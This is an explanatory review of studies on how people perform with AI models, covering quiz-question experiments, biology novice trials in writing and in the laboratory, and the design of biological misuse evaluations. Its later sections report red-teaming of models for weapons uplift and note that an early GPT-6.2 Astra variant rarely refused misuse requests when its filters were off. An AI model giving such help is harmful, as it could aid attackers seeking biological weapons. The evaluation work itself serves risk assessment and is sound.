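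The estimated correlation between solo ability (θ) and ability with AI (κ) is 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54, so solo ability predicts only about 12% of the variation in κ. If working with AI took only skill at the task, the two would be almost perfectly correlated. An equation with a single ability per person also predicted unseen answers clearly worse than one with both abilities.

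But the correlation of 0.34 is probably too low. When people answered only three questions alone, the typical uncertainty about one person's solo ability (0.91 units) was larger than the spread between people (0.85). The statistical method allows for this, but the correlation still rose to 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone. At that value, solo ability predicts about 41% of the variation in κ.

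When Riedl and Weidmann estimated solo ability separately from two sets of solo questions, the two estimates correlated at 0.82. That makes 0.82 a fairer benchmark than 1 for the 0.64 correlation. The intervals around 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79) and 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98) overlap. The data still favor a separate ability, but it may be much smaller than the headline figure implies.

Solo skill also mattered less when people had a chatbot. In the larger equation, one unit of it adds 1.00 to the log-odds when people work alone and 0.46 when they work with AI (interval 0.24 to 0.77). For someone with a 50% chance of getting a question right, that unit would raise the chance to 73% alone and 61% with AI. Being one standard deviation above average in collaboration skill would raise it from 50% to 66%. The smaller effect of solo skill with AI fits the customer support studies, where the tool partly made up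 for skill that weaker workers lacked.

Collaboration skill also appeared to help more on questions that the model tended to get right, but solo skill showed no such pattern. If so, collaboration skill is more about getting good answers from the model and recognising them than about correcting its mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker, because adding these interactions improved the predictions only slightly, by 5.8 points with a standard error of 4.8.

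### How a 32-point gap between models became six

On their own, GPT-4o scored 71% and Llama 39%. When people used the models, the 32-point gap shrank to about six points. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that people can do nearly as well with a model that fails most questions alone as with one that answers most of them correctly.

Part of the shrinkage comes from the answer format. The 71% and 39% are scores for single-letter answers, which leave a model no room to work through a problem. Chang and colleagues also had the models answer in ordinary text, as a chatbot would. The averages below weight their results by the number of questions in each subject.

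**Accuracy on the 396 questions**

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single letter | 71% | 39% | 32 points |
| Model alone, free text | 87% | 64% | 23 points |
| People with the model | 78% | 69% to 73% | 6 to 9 points |

Letting the models write out their answers narrows the gap between GPT-4o and Llama by nine points, before any person is involved. People account for the rest of the reduction. Those working with GPT-4o scored nine points lower than it did alone, and those working with Llama scored five to nine points higher than it did alone.

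With GPT-4o, much of the loss came from how people asked. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the participant ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone. The chatbot gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in the rest, often because the participant had asked a related question that left out something essential. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, patients failed to get much of a model's knowledge for the same reason. In Chang's study, Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o, so people had more chances to correct it, and they more often chose the right answer after it had given a wrong one.

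Whether a team shows synergy also depends on which of the model's scores in the table is the baseline. Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" for gains from the joint process that neither partner's contribution explains. By the stricter definition used earlier, doing better than either alone, people with GPT-4o show synergy if the baseline is the model's single-letter score of 71%, but not if it is the free-text score of 87%. People with Llama show synergy against both of Llama's scores. As in most experiments on human-AI teams, working together helped when the model was weak, but the team did worse than the model alone when the model was strong.

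### Did people simply copy the answers?

The gains may have come from people adopting answers that the chatbot already had, in which case κ would mostly measure willingness to copy. Riedl and Weidmann tested this in several ways, but most of the tests rely on the single-letter scores.

Adjusting for how often the model solved each question alone left 73% of the spread between people. The adjustment should have removed the whole spread if people differed only because some had questions that suited their chatbot. The remaining spread suggests that the people themselves differed, though the difference could be in how readily they copied the chatbot's answers.

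The next test looked at questions the model could not solve alone, where copying its answers should not help. People improved on these too, by 0.80 log-odds compared with 1.40 on the questions it could solve, and those who gained more on one kind tended to gain more on the other (correlation 0.80). However, "could not solve" meant that the model was right 50% of the time or less when it answered with a single letter. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49% with single letters and 85% in free text, and on elementary mathematics Llama went from 43% to 88%. The chatbot must therefore have been able to solve many of these questions in conversation, and someone who copied its answers would have improved on them.

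Another test used the people who answered first alone and then with the chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann took the 1,395 cases where either the person's first answer or the model's own answer was right, but not both. They added the percentage of right first answers that people kept to the percentage of wrong ones that they corrected. Someone who always copied the model, never copied it, or tossed a coin would score 100. The participants scored 147, so they seem to have had some idea of when to rely on the model.

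The single-letter scores could inflate this sum too. If the chatbot failed a question in the test but answered it correctly in conversation, someone who copied that answer would appear to have wisely kept a right answer. When Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for judging the model by question rather than by conversation, about 45 of the 47 extra points remained. But their adjustment still starts from the single-letter scores, so it doesn't fully rule out this inflation.

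The most convincing test uses the free-text scores. On questions that both the person and the model would probably get wrong alone, people with AI beat the more accurate of the two by 4.6 points (interval 0.9 to 8.1). Good judgement about whose answer to use could explain that much. People with high collaboration skill also beat a stricter ceiling by 7.0 points, though the interval runs from 0.2 to 13.5. This ceiling counts a question as solved whenever either partner would have solved it alone, so if the person had a 30% chance and the model 40%, it would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%. Some of the 7.0 points could also come from asking the chatbot again, which a script could do.

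The conversations suggest that most gains involved taking the chatbot's answer. In a pilot by Chang and colleagues, people changed a wrong answer to a right one 66 times, and in 63 of these the new answer matched the chatbot's. Even on questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time, it had given the right answer in nearly half of the conversations that ended with the person answering correctly. The gains can therefore reflect both copying and skill at working with AI, since that skill may consist largely of asking in a way that produces a right answer and then knowing to accept it.

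### When the AI gives advice but cannot converse

Riedl and Weidmann also needed to check that their method doesn't find this kind of joint gain everywhere, so they reanalysed data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). That study chose questions on which people and an AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test (the LSAT). Some worked alone, while others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, usually with an explanation, but couldn't ask it anything.

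The reanalysis covers 1,621 people and 65,840 answers.

**Results from the reanalysis by Riedl and Weidmann**

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change from people alone where the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Change from people alone where the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

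People with AI did better than either people alone or the AI alone on all three tasks, which is synergy in the strict sense. But they gained only where the AI was right, and they did worse than people alone on all 23 questions it got wrong. They achieved 21% to 38% of the improvement they would have made if they had always known when to follow it. Explanations didn't help, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, as Bansal and colleagues had found. The LSAT result may depend on the particular 20 questions, since the advantage could be zero on a new set (interval −2.1 to 9.9 points).

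Riedl and Weidmann take the contrast to show that conversation allows gains that one-way advice does not. That is plausible, since a person can challenge a chatbot or ask it to try again. But the two datasets also record the AI's mistakes differently. Bansal and colleagues knew what advice each person saw, while in the tests on unsolvable questions in ChatBench, the advice is inferred from how the model did in a separate test. Chang and colleagues released the conversations, so researchers could sort the answers by what the chatbot told each person. If people who got a wrong answer from the chatbot still did better than they would have alone, the case for a real difference between conversation and one-way advice would be much stronger.

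The reanalysis shows why a good score with AI is hard to interpret. People varied widely in how readily they deferred to the AI, and on two of the three tasks they varied nearly as much in deference as in judgement. Someone who defers a lot will look more or less skilled depending on how accurate the AI is. Each ChatBench participant used one model on one subject, so the study can't show whether people who are good with GPT-4o on mathematics are also good with another model on physics.

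### What might the skill consist of?

Riedl and Weidmann propose that collaboration skill comes partly from perspective-taking, the ability to work out what someone else knows and intends. An LLM scored each participant's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of it, such as giving the chatbot missing context or questioning its reasoning. These scores predicted how well people did with AI but did not clearly predict how well they did alone.

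The scored behaviours are also features of a good prompt. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that someone who has learned to include all the details will score well even without thinking about what the chatbot knows. They controlled for the length, spelling and readability of messages, and scored each person from messages about other questions, but neither step separates perspective-taking from practice at writing prompts. The scores also correlate only weakly with collaboration skill, at 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that skill. Testing people's perspective-taking before they saw a chatbot would provide much better evidence.

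Everyone worked alone first, so practice could have inflated the apparent benefit of AI. Riedl and Weidmann checked this with the people who answered a second set of questions alone, and found slight fatigue rather than improvement from practice. The multiple-choice format is a bigger problem. Its ceiling effect makes AI look more equalising than it might be in open-ended work, and people can recognise a right answer among four options even when they couldn't have produced it themselves.

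Anand and Idan ran a trial in which 179 students taught themselves how language models work. They call skill at working with AI "AI interaction competence" and define it as the ability to write precise prompts, check the output and refine it over several attempts. Students with more of this competence gained more from ChatGPT (p < 0.05), but neither grades nor prior knowledge made a detectable difference to the gain (p = 0.59 for grades). In a further analysis, students who knew little about the subject gained more than others, but only if their interaction competence was high. Novices did no better with an extra hour of study a day, averaging 0.37 with it and 0.38 without.

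This agrees with the ChatBench result that skill at working alone is a poor predictor of who benefits from AI. Unlike in ChatBench, the outcome here is learning, since students took the final exam with a page of notes instead of a chatbot. The competence therefore helped them learn and not just answer questions.

But the measure is unclear. Anand and Idan first list it among the things students rated about themselves in a survey, but later say they inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to rate it. They don't explain how they scored that behaviour, and they don't report an effect size. The exam was also about language models, so students who were good at prompting may simply have known more about the topic. Students' competence scores correlated with their first exam results (0.46), although the analysis controlled for them. The finding needs repeating on an unrelated subject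 with a published scoring method.

Calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, is easier to isolate because researchers can measure it before anyone uses AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Caplin and colleagues in which people judged whether someone in a photograph was over 21. Among people of equal ability, those with better calibration gained more from AI. The paper's own analysis of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays found that those with lower unaided accuracy tended to gain more, and that this link became clearer after controlling for calibration. Some of that link may be regression to the mean. Calibration is still plausibly part of collaboration skill, since people can better judge when to take advice if they know when they are likely to be wrong.

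### Will the skill matter when models are far better than their users?

Riedl and Weidmann expect stronger models to increase the value of collaboration skill, because the skill helped more on questions the model could answer. Even if this is true in log-odds, it could make little practical difference. One standard deviation more skill adds about 16 percentage points when accuracy is 50%, but the same increase in log-odds adds about two points when accuracy is 95%.

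Strong models also make the skill harder to measure. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, adapt item response theory to this problem with an "AI floor", c, the chance of passing a question by the best effortless method, such as pasting it in and submitting the reply:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) × logistic(ability − difficulty).

If c is close to 1, nearly everyone passes, so the question barely distinguishes between people. For a person whose ability matches the question's difficulty, it provides (1 − c) / (1 + c) of the information it would with no floor. With a floor of 50%, a test needs three times as many questions for the same precision, and with a floor of 90% it needs 19 times as many. Peh and colleagues point out that nobody screened the ChatBench questions for high floors. Participants couldn't paste the questions, so copying took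 some effort, but GPT-4o's free-text score of 87% suggests that many floors were high.

Peh and colleagues also found it difficult to write tasks that a current model could not do alone. In about 700 simulated attempts, the model handled many of the usual complications, including conflicting figures and errors planted in a draft. Of 16 workplace tasks, ten initially seemed safe from plain copying, but only three held up in every condition against slightly cleverer shortcuts, such as passing each new message to the model. The tasks that held up best depended on something outside the original prompt, such as information that arrived later or an action that the person had to take. The researchers are developing a commercial test and used no human candidates, so these results are better evidence about the model than about people.

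## Why did novices gain much in written biology tasks and little in the laboratory?

In 2025, two trials gave biology novices largely the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices answering written questions did several times better with the models than without them, while novices working in a laboratory did about as well either way. A chatbot can supply knowledge but can't do the work by hand, though a later reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests that this explains less of the difference than it first seemed to.

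### Written questions

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices in two cohorts. Ten people with non-science backgrounds, such as English and film, answered the shorter questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding and design tasks, usually one each and in only one condition. The eight sets of tasks had time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. The control condition allowed web searches but no LLMs.

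The study's headline figure of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models were right about 3.4 times as often. The gain is large, but they still got most of the questions wrong.

Novices with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a long design task, they averaged 0.53 and the control group averaged 0.58. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that the task was based on, so nobody needed a model to find it. If that explains the result, some of the uplift on the other sets may have come from finding the right source quickly.

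### Were the models better on their own?

On several sets the models scored higher alone than the novices who were using them, but not on all.

**Average scores, from Zhang and colleagues**

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques (40 questions) | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench, on research skills (28 questions) | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Practical work with pathogens (40 questions) | 0.413 | 0.411 on average |
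| Humanity's Last Exam, on many subjects (18 questions) | 0.278 | 0.107 on average, 0.211 for the best |

The two columns come from different tests. The models answered each question from a single prompt, while the novices had at least an hour and a half per question and could search the web, compare several models and use a tool that writes research reports. The models also had to pick out every correct statement from a list, whereas on LAB-Bench the novices chose a single answer, which is easier.

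These differences mostly favour the novices, so the first two rows are good evidence that the novices left much of the available help unused. The exception is that the paper often compares novices with the best-scoring model, which favours the models because novices couldn't know in advance which one that would be.

The exceptions are much weaker evidence that novices added something. On the pathogen questions, novices only matched the average model, so the best model must have done at least about as well. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices' score of 0.278 would correspond to five right answers out of 18, and the best model's 0.211 to just under four. A difference of about one question is too small to support the researchers' suggestion that working with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. Some participants also found the exam's questions posted online in full, so the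 researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

According to the researchers' automated coding of the written responses, 83% of the novices with models tried to check the output rather than simply copying it, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Even so, only about 45% of the answers they gave with complete confidence were right. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

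Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no LLMs, and the study does not show what trained biologists could do with the same models. Scale AI, which ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, therefore overstates the result when it concludes in its summary that an LLM can sometimes approximate years of study in hours.

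### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the eight-week trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 novices had an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. They had to find their own methods, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out what to ask.

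**Share of novices who succeeded, from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?***

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models greatly lowering or greatly raising the success rate.

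The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Outside forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were still too high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the forecasting survey, which included 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

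The trial's result is noisy enough that it could differ from the written study's by chance alone. If the models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, success would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%. The trial's interval ends at about 17%, so an effect that large is unlikely. But multiplying the odds by 2.63, the low end of the written study's interval, would have given about 16%, which is within the trial's interval. The difference between the studies is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

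After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, which gives a more precise answer. They estimated that access to LLMs would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests a modest benefit, well below the written study's 3.4, though there may be no benefit.

People with models also got further before failing. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the LLM arm than of the control arm reached the step. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are sequential and an early lead tends to carry forward. Allowing for that, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the models helped people progress. The main outcome doesn't count partial progress, so someone who nearly finishes scores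 the same as someone who never started, whereas in the written study every right answer counted.

A smaller trial gave a more favourable result but is much weaker evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory on a three-day task. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. A gap at least that large in the model's favour would occur about a quarter of the time even if the model made no difference. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck. After second attempts, the paper reports four successes with the model and three without, although its description of the control group accounts for only two.

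The pilot's observations are more useful than its score. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. A written exam probably wouldn't reveal that fault.

### Were the novices' hands the problem?

Many readers took the laboratory result as evidence that tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice rather than reading, is important. Refusals don't explain the result well, because the models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers.

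The results for individual tasks do not fit the tacit-knowledge account well. Growing cells depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people normally learn from someone experienced. On this account, it should have been one of the tasks where a chatbot helped least. Yet more than half of the Internet arm succeeded at it, and the gain from the models, in percentage points, was larger than on any other task. The LLM arm did worse than the Internet arm only at assembling DNA, which began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer.

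Before starting the physical work, participants had to select the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines that choice. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND used the trial's records, laboratory notebooks and LLM transcripts to reconstruct what the 77 participants who had access to LLMs did.

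This step looked easy in the original data, where 56 of the 60 people who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed, which suggested that most people knew what to do but couldn't do it.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones. Someone who can't tell which suggestion is correct can order them all and choose later. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded each person by what they used in their last attempt. Only 33 had used the right pieces, and four of those had used a method that wouldn't work. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

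**Where the other 65 people with models failed at assembling DNA**

| Point of failure | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong pieces | 4 | 27 |
| Right pieces, wrong method | not counted separately | 4 |
| Later, during or after the physical work | 44 | 17 |

Both columns cover the same 65 people who failed. In the first column, 68% of the failures came after the planning was apparently complete. In the second, only 26% came after that point, and nearly half came from plans that could not have worked however skillfully they were carried out.

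The recoding also weakens some of the evidence that models helped people progress. Requesting the correct materials was one of the 22 steps, and a person could pass it without knowing which materials were correct.

### What the 41% can and cannot show

The 29 people who reached that stage with a workable plan had selected themselves by getting the plan right, so we can't conclude that 41% of novices could do the physical work if someone gave them a good plan. Those 29 may have been more careful or better at solving problems, which would also help at the bench. On the cell-growing task, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed.

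If the 31 people with unworkable plans had received good ones and then succeeded as often as the 29, there would have been about 13 more successes, for a total of 25 out of 77, or 32%. At half that success rate, there would have been about six more, for a total of 18, or 23%. If none of them could do the physical work, the total would have stayed at 12, or 16%. We can't tell from the data which case is right, because nobody with an unworkable plan had a chance to succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues make the same point and say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%".

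Coding people by their last attempt could also misclassify some failures. A novice might choose the right pieces but spoil the physical work. Because a failed attempt doesn't necessarily show what went wrong, they might conclude that the choice was wrong and switch to other pieces. The reanalysis would then count them as having chosen wrongly, even though the first problem was in the physical work.

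Finally, these counts explain only why people with models failed. Measuring uplift also requires the same breakdown for the Internet arm. About 14 of that arm's 76 members succeeded at assembling DNA without a model, so people with models did no better overall than people who had only searched the web. If the Internet arm made as many wrong choices, the models' advice was no better than a search, but if it made fewer, the models may have misled people who would otherwise have chosen correctly.

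### The model's mistake or the user's?

A wrong choice in a notebook doesn't prove that the model recommended it. The participant might have ignored good advice or asked a question too vague to answer. But the transcripts are evidence that the models contributed to the errors. Active Site's original paper had already noted that the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and materials for this task, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that they frequently gave incorrect advice.

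They also found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much less reliably than 2026 models do, and that the newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. Some failures are therefore hard to attribute to the novice or the model alone. If a novice leaves out necessary information and the model guesses instead of asking for it, the mistake results from their interaction, and either a more complete prompt or a better model could have prevented it.

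Other failures are easier to assign to the model or the novice. If the novice supplied everything relevant and the model still recommended the wrong pieces, the model was at fault. The model was also at fault for the imaginary red button. An expert might have caught that error, but a novice with no independent way of knowing better did nothing wrong by believing it. If the model gave sound advice and the novice rejected it or contaminated the sample, the novice was at fault.

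By this standard, the 31 unworkable plans include failures of the model and of the exchange, and perhaps some cases where people ignored good advice. Sorting them would require reading each transcript, and running the same prompts on a newer model would help. The operators were probably mostly responsible for the 17 later failures, but the model may have contributed, since a person doing physical work can still ask it what went wrong and get a bad answer. The 17 people who never requested materials are the hardest to classify, because participants could choose which tasks to work on and some left the trial early.

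The trial provides little evidence that simply using the models more would have solved the problem. On the cell-growing task, heavier users were not clearly more successful, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. Four in ten people in the LLM arm never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose something that had gone wrong and that they couldn't describe. Participants had received only general training, so practice with this kind of work might have helped more than extra hours of unguided use.

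The written study's largest gain was on a coding task involving DNA sequences, where novices averaged 0.78 with models and 0.17 without. Models of the same generation could thus help novices a great deal with computational work on DNA. Those novices could program and had a precisely stated task. The laboratory novices had a goal and an inventory, and many couldn't tell that the model's selection was wrong until days of work had failed. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that the gap between written and laboratory gains arose partly in the planning, well before the hands-on work began.

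### Why the null result ages

Active Site's participants worked from June to August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. By November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues had shown that newer models no longer made some of the mistakes that contributed to the result. Active Site calls the trial a "snapshot" and recommends repeating such studies regularly.

Some parts of the result will become outdated sooner than others. The next model could stop giving wrong advice about which materials to use, even if the novices don't change. Vague prompts can become less of a problem as models improve and people get used to them. Clumsy physical work should change more slowly. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 failed, so most novices might still be unable to finish this task in eight weeks even with a model that planned perfectly.

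A null result with a 2025 model is weak evidence about what novices could do with a later one. A positive result stays informative for longer, because similar people can probably still succeed while that model or a better one is available to them. The upper limit of 2.62 in Active Site's pooled estimate therefore applies to novices using mid-2025 models, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a limit on what current models can add.

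The reanalysis gives good reason to expect more uplift from 2026 models than from those of mid-2025, but measuring how much more would take another laboratory trial with human participants. METR (2026) notes that o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025, yet this did not lead to a clear gain for novices that summer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's latest flagship model highly capable on biology benchmarks, but with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up.

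## Whose skill should a misuse evaluation test?

Anyone who designs a misuse evaluation has to decide whether to test the model with an untrained person, a trained scientist, a specialist in the dangerous subject, or no user at all. Each choice represents a different attacker and puts a different kind of bound on the risk.

**What a result can show about other operators**

| Operator | Threat it represents | If the attempt succeeds | If the attempt fails |
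|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained person | Someone with no relevant training who wants to use a known weapon | Lower bound: more skilled people could probably do it too | No upper bound on more skilled people |
| Trained scientist | A scientist working outside their own specialty | Lower bound for specialists, but not for untrained people | Rough upper bound for untrained people |
| Specialist | A team that already has rare expertise, perhaps with a state behind it | Little evidence about anyone else | Rough upper bound for everyone |
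| No operator | Someone who can start an AI agent but adds nothing more | Lower bound for anyone who can start the agent | No upper bound, since a person might fix its mistakes |

These bounds apply to how often people succeed with the model, not to uplift. Specialists who would succeed 90% of the time anyway can gain at most 10 percentage points, but the same model might raise untrained people's success rate from 5% to 45%. So a trial that finds little uplift among specialists does not bound the uplift for anyone else.

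The upper bounds are rough even for success rates, because they assume that better-trained people use the model at least as well as novices do, which isn't always true. In the written biology study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and in the dermatology study, the physicians' largest losses came from rejecting correct advice. A scientist who overrules a good model could do worse than an untrained person who copies it.

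Safeguards also affect which attacker a trial represents. Companies often test a version of the model with its safeguards removed, so the operator stands for someone who also has the skill to get past them. With safeguards on, a low score may reflect the model's refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests on one of its misuse tests when the separate filters around the model were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. The second variant would be much less useful to an attacker, though it may have known just as much.

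### Biologists with the model, and the model alone

Few misuse trials test the model alone on the task they give to people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes one that did. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners in April 2026. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a virus that is difficult to produce but already described in the scientific literature. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic also ran the model five times as an agent, with extra tools and no biologist.

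**Critical failures per protocol, from Anthropic**

| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Another six biologists could use only the internet. *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card, takes average marks from the card's chart. They range from 0.27 (about 26 points on the 96-point marking scheme) for an internet-only control group to 0.68 (about 65 points) for the agent.

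Anthropic found that biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, so the model's effect was augmentation. The size of the effect is uncertain because one unusually good or bad biologist can greatly change the average of a group of six.

The comparison between models is weaker. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, yet the biologists using it averaged one more critical failure. They also had three days to use their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.5 group had four. A difference of one failure could therefore come from the conditions or from chance. Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 2.3 fewer failures than those using Opus 4.6, which is a larger difference, but Anthropic calls only the gap with the control group significant.

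None of the groups averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, the threshold Anthropic had set in advance for a notable result. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two. Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect protocol would be difficult for experts to carry out.

The near-tie between the agent and the assisted biologists matters more for choosing an operator. All five of the agent's protocols scored at or above the median for biologists using the same model. If the agent were no better than those 12 biologists, all five runs would outrank at least half of them about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that the agent was better, but there is no sign of synergy between the biologists and the model.

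If the biologists really added nothing, someone without a biology degree could have obtained a similar document by starting the same agent. The trial's result would then apply, at least in theory, to people with much less training. Anyone who assumed the 4.3 required a PhD would underestimate how many people could achieve it.

But equal averages do not prove that the biologists added nothing. They may have corrected some of the model's errors and introduced others, as the physicians did in the diagnosis studies. The agent also had more tools. Comparing which of the 18 failures each protocol contained would help explain the result. If the agent and the biologists made the same mistakes, the biologists were probably passing on the model's errors. If they made different ones, a better way of combining their work might beat both. A group with no biology training, using the same agent, would test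 whether the biologists' PhD training mattered.

### Does the model help most where the user knows least?

More than a dozen specialists also red-teamed Mythos Preview for Anthropic, which means they deliberately looked for dangerous abilities. They rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields, a 3 meant that it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant that it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

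Several specialists independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One cautioned that this impression may partly come from the difficulty of recognising errors outside one's own field. Both could be true, because a virologist will learn more from the model about chemistry than about virology, but will also miss more of its mistakes. Anthropic could check how accurate the impression is by having chemists mark the chemistry answers that virologists found useful.

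The faults the specialists found in the model are a reason to take the caution seriously. They reported that it favoured complicated approaches over simple ones, stated speculation as confidently as established steps, and elaborated on flawed ideas instead of challenging them. One evaluator wrote that some of its technical suggestions "would actually guarantee failure". A specialist can reject such suggestions, but an untrained person may spend weeks on them. The people who get the most new information from the model may therefore be the least able to tell which of it is correct.

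These ratings are also opinions about uplift, not measurements of it, since they do not compare the specialists' results with and without the model. The second trial with Mythos Preview came closer to measuring performance. Ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model. Expert graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they found technical gaps in even the best. Specialists, by contrast, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. The model therefore did not bring the ten biologists up to the specialists' level, although the trial did not measure how much worse they would have done without it.

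### OpenAI's trial of experts and students

In a trial published in January 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Participants answered questions about creating biological threats. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

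The experts' measured gain was about three and a half times the students', the opposite of what the red team's remark about Mythos Preview would lead us to expect. However, the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. Because the groups differed in both skill and model, we can't tell from this trial which caused the gap. With only 25 people in each arm, the gap could also be due to chance.

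OpenAI tested experts and novices again with GPT-4o later in 2024, and judged that the model did not reach even the company's medium-risk threshold. Results for models this old have no bearing on current risk. But randomizing separately within each skill level is still the right way to measure how skill and model access interact, as long as everyone gets the same model.

### How a threshold names its operator

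Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In April 2026, its wording covered significant help to attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing.

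Anthropic acknowledged that, taken literally, that wording already applied to many models, because they gave such teams significant help simply by making them more productive. Its *Risk Report* for August 2026 lists an updated threshold for novel weapons. In its card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes CB-2 as functionally replacing rare expert talent.

The two versions of CB-2 call for different experiments. Researchers can test whether a model helps an expert team by comparing similar teams with and without it. To test whether it replaces an expert, they need to compare a team that has the model but no specialist with one that has a specialist but no model. A model might do either without the other. Anthropic thought Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but judged, with some uncertainty, that the later Mythos 5.1 still could not replace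 rare experts.

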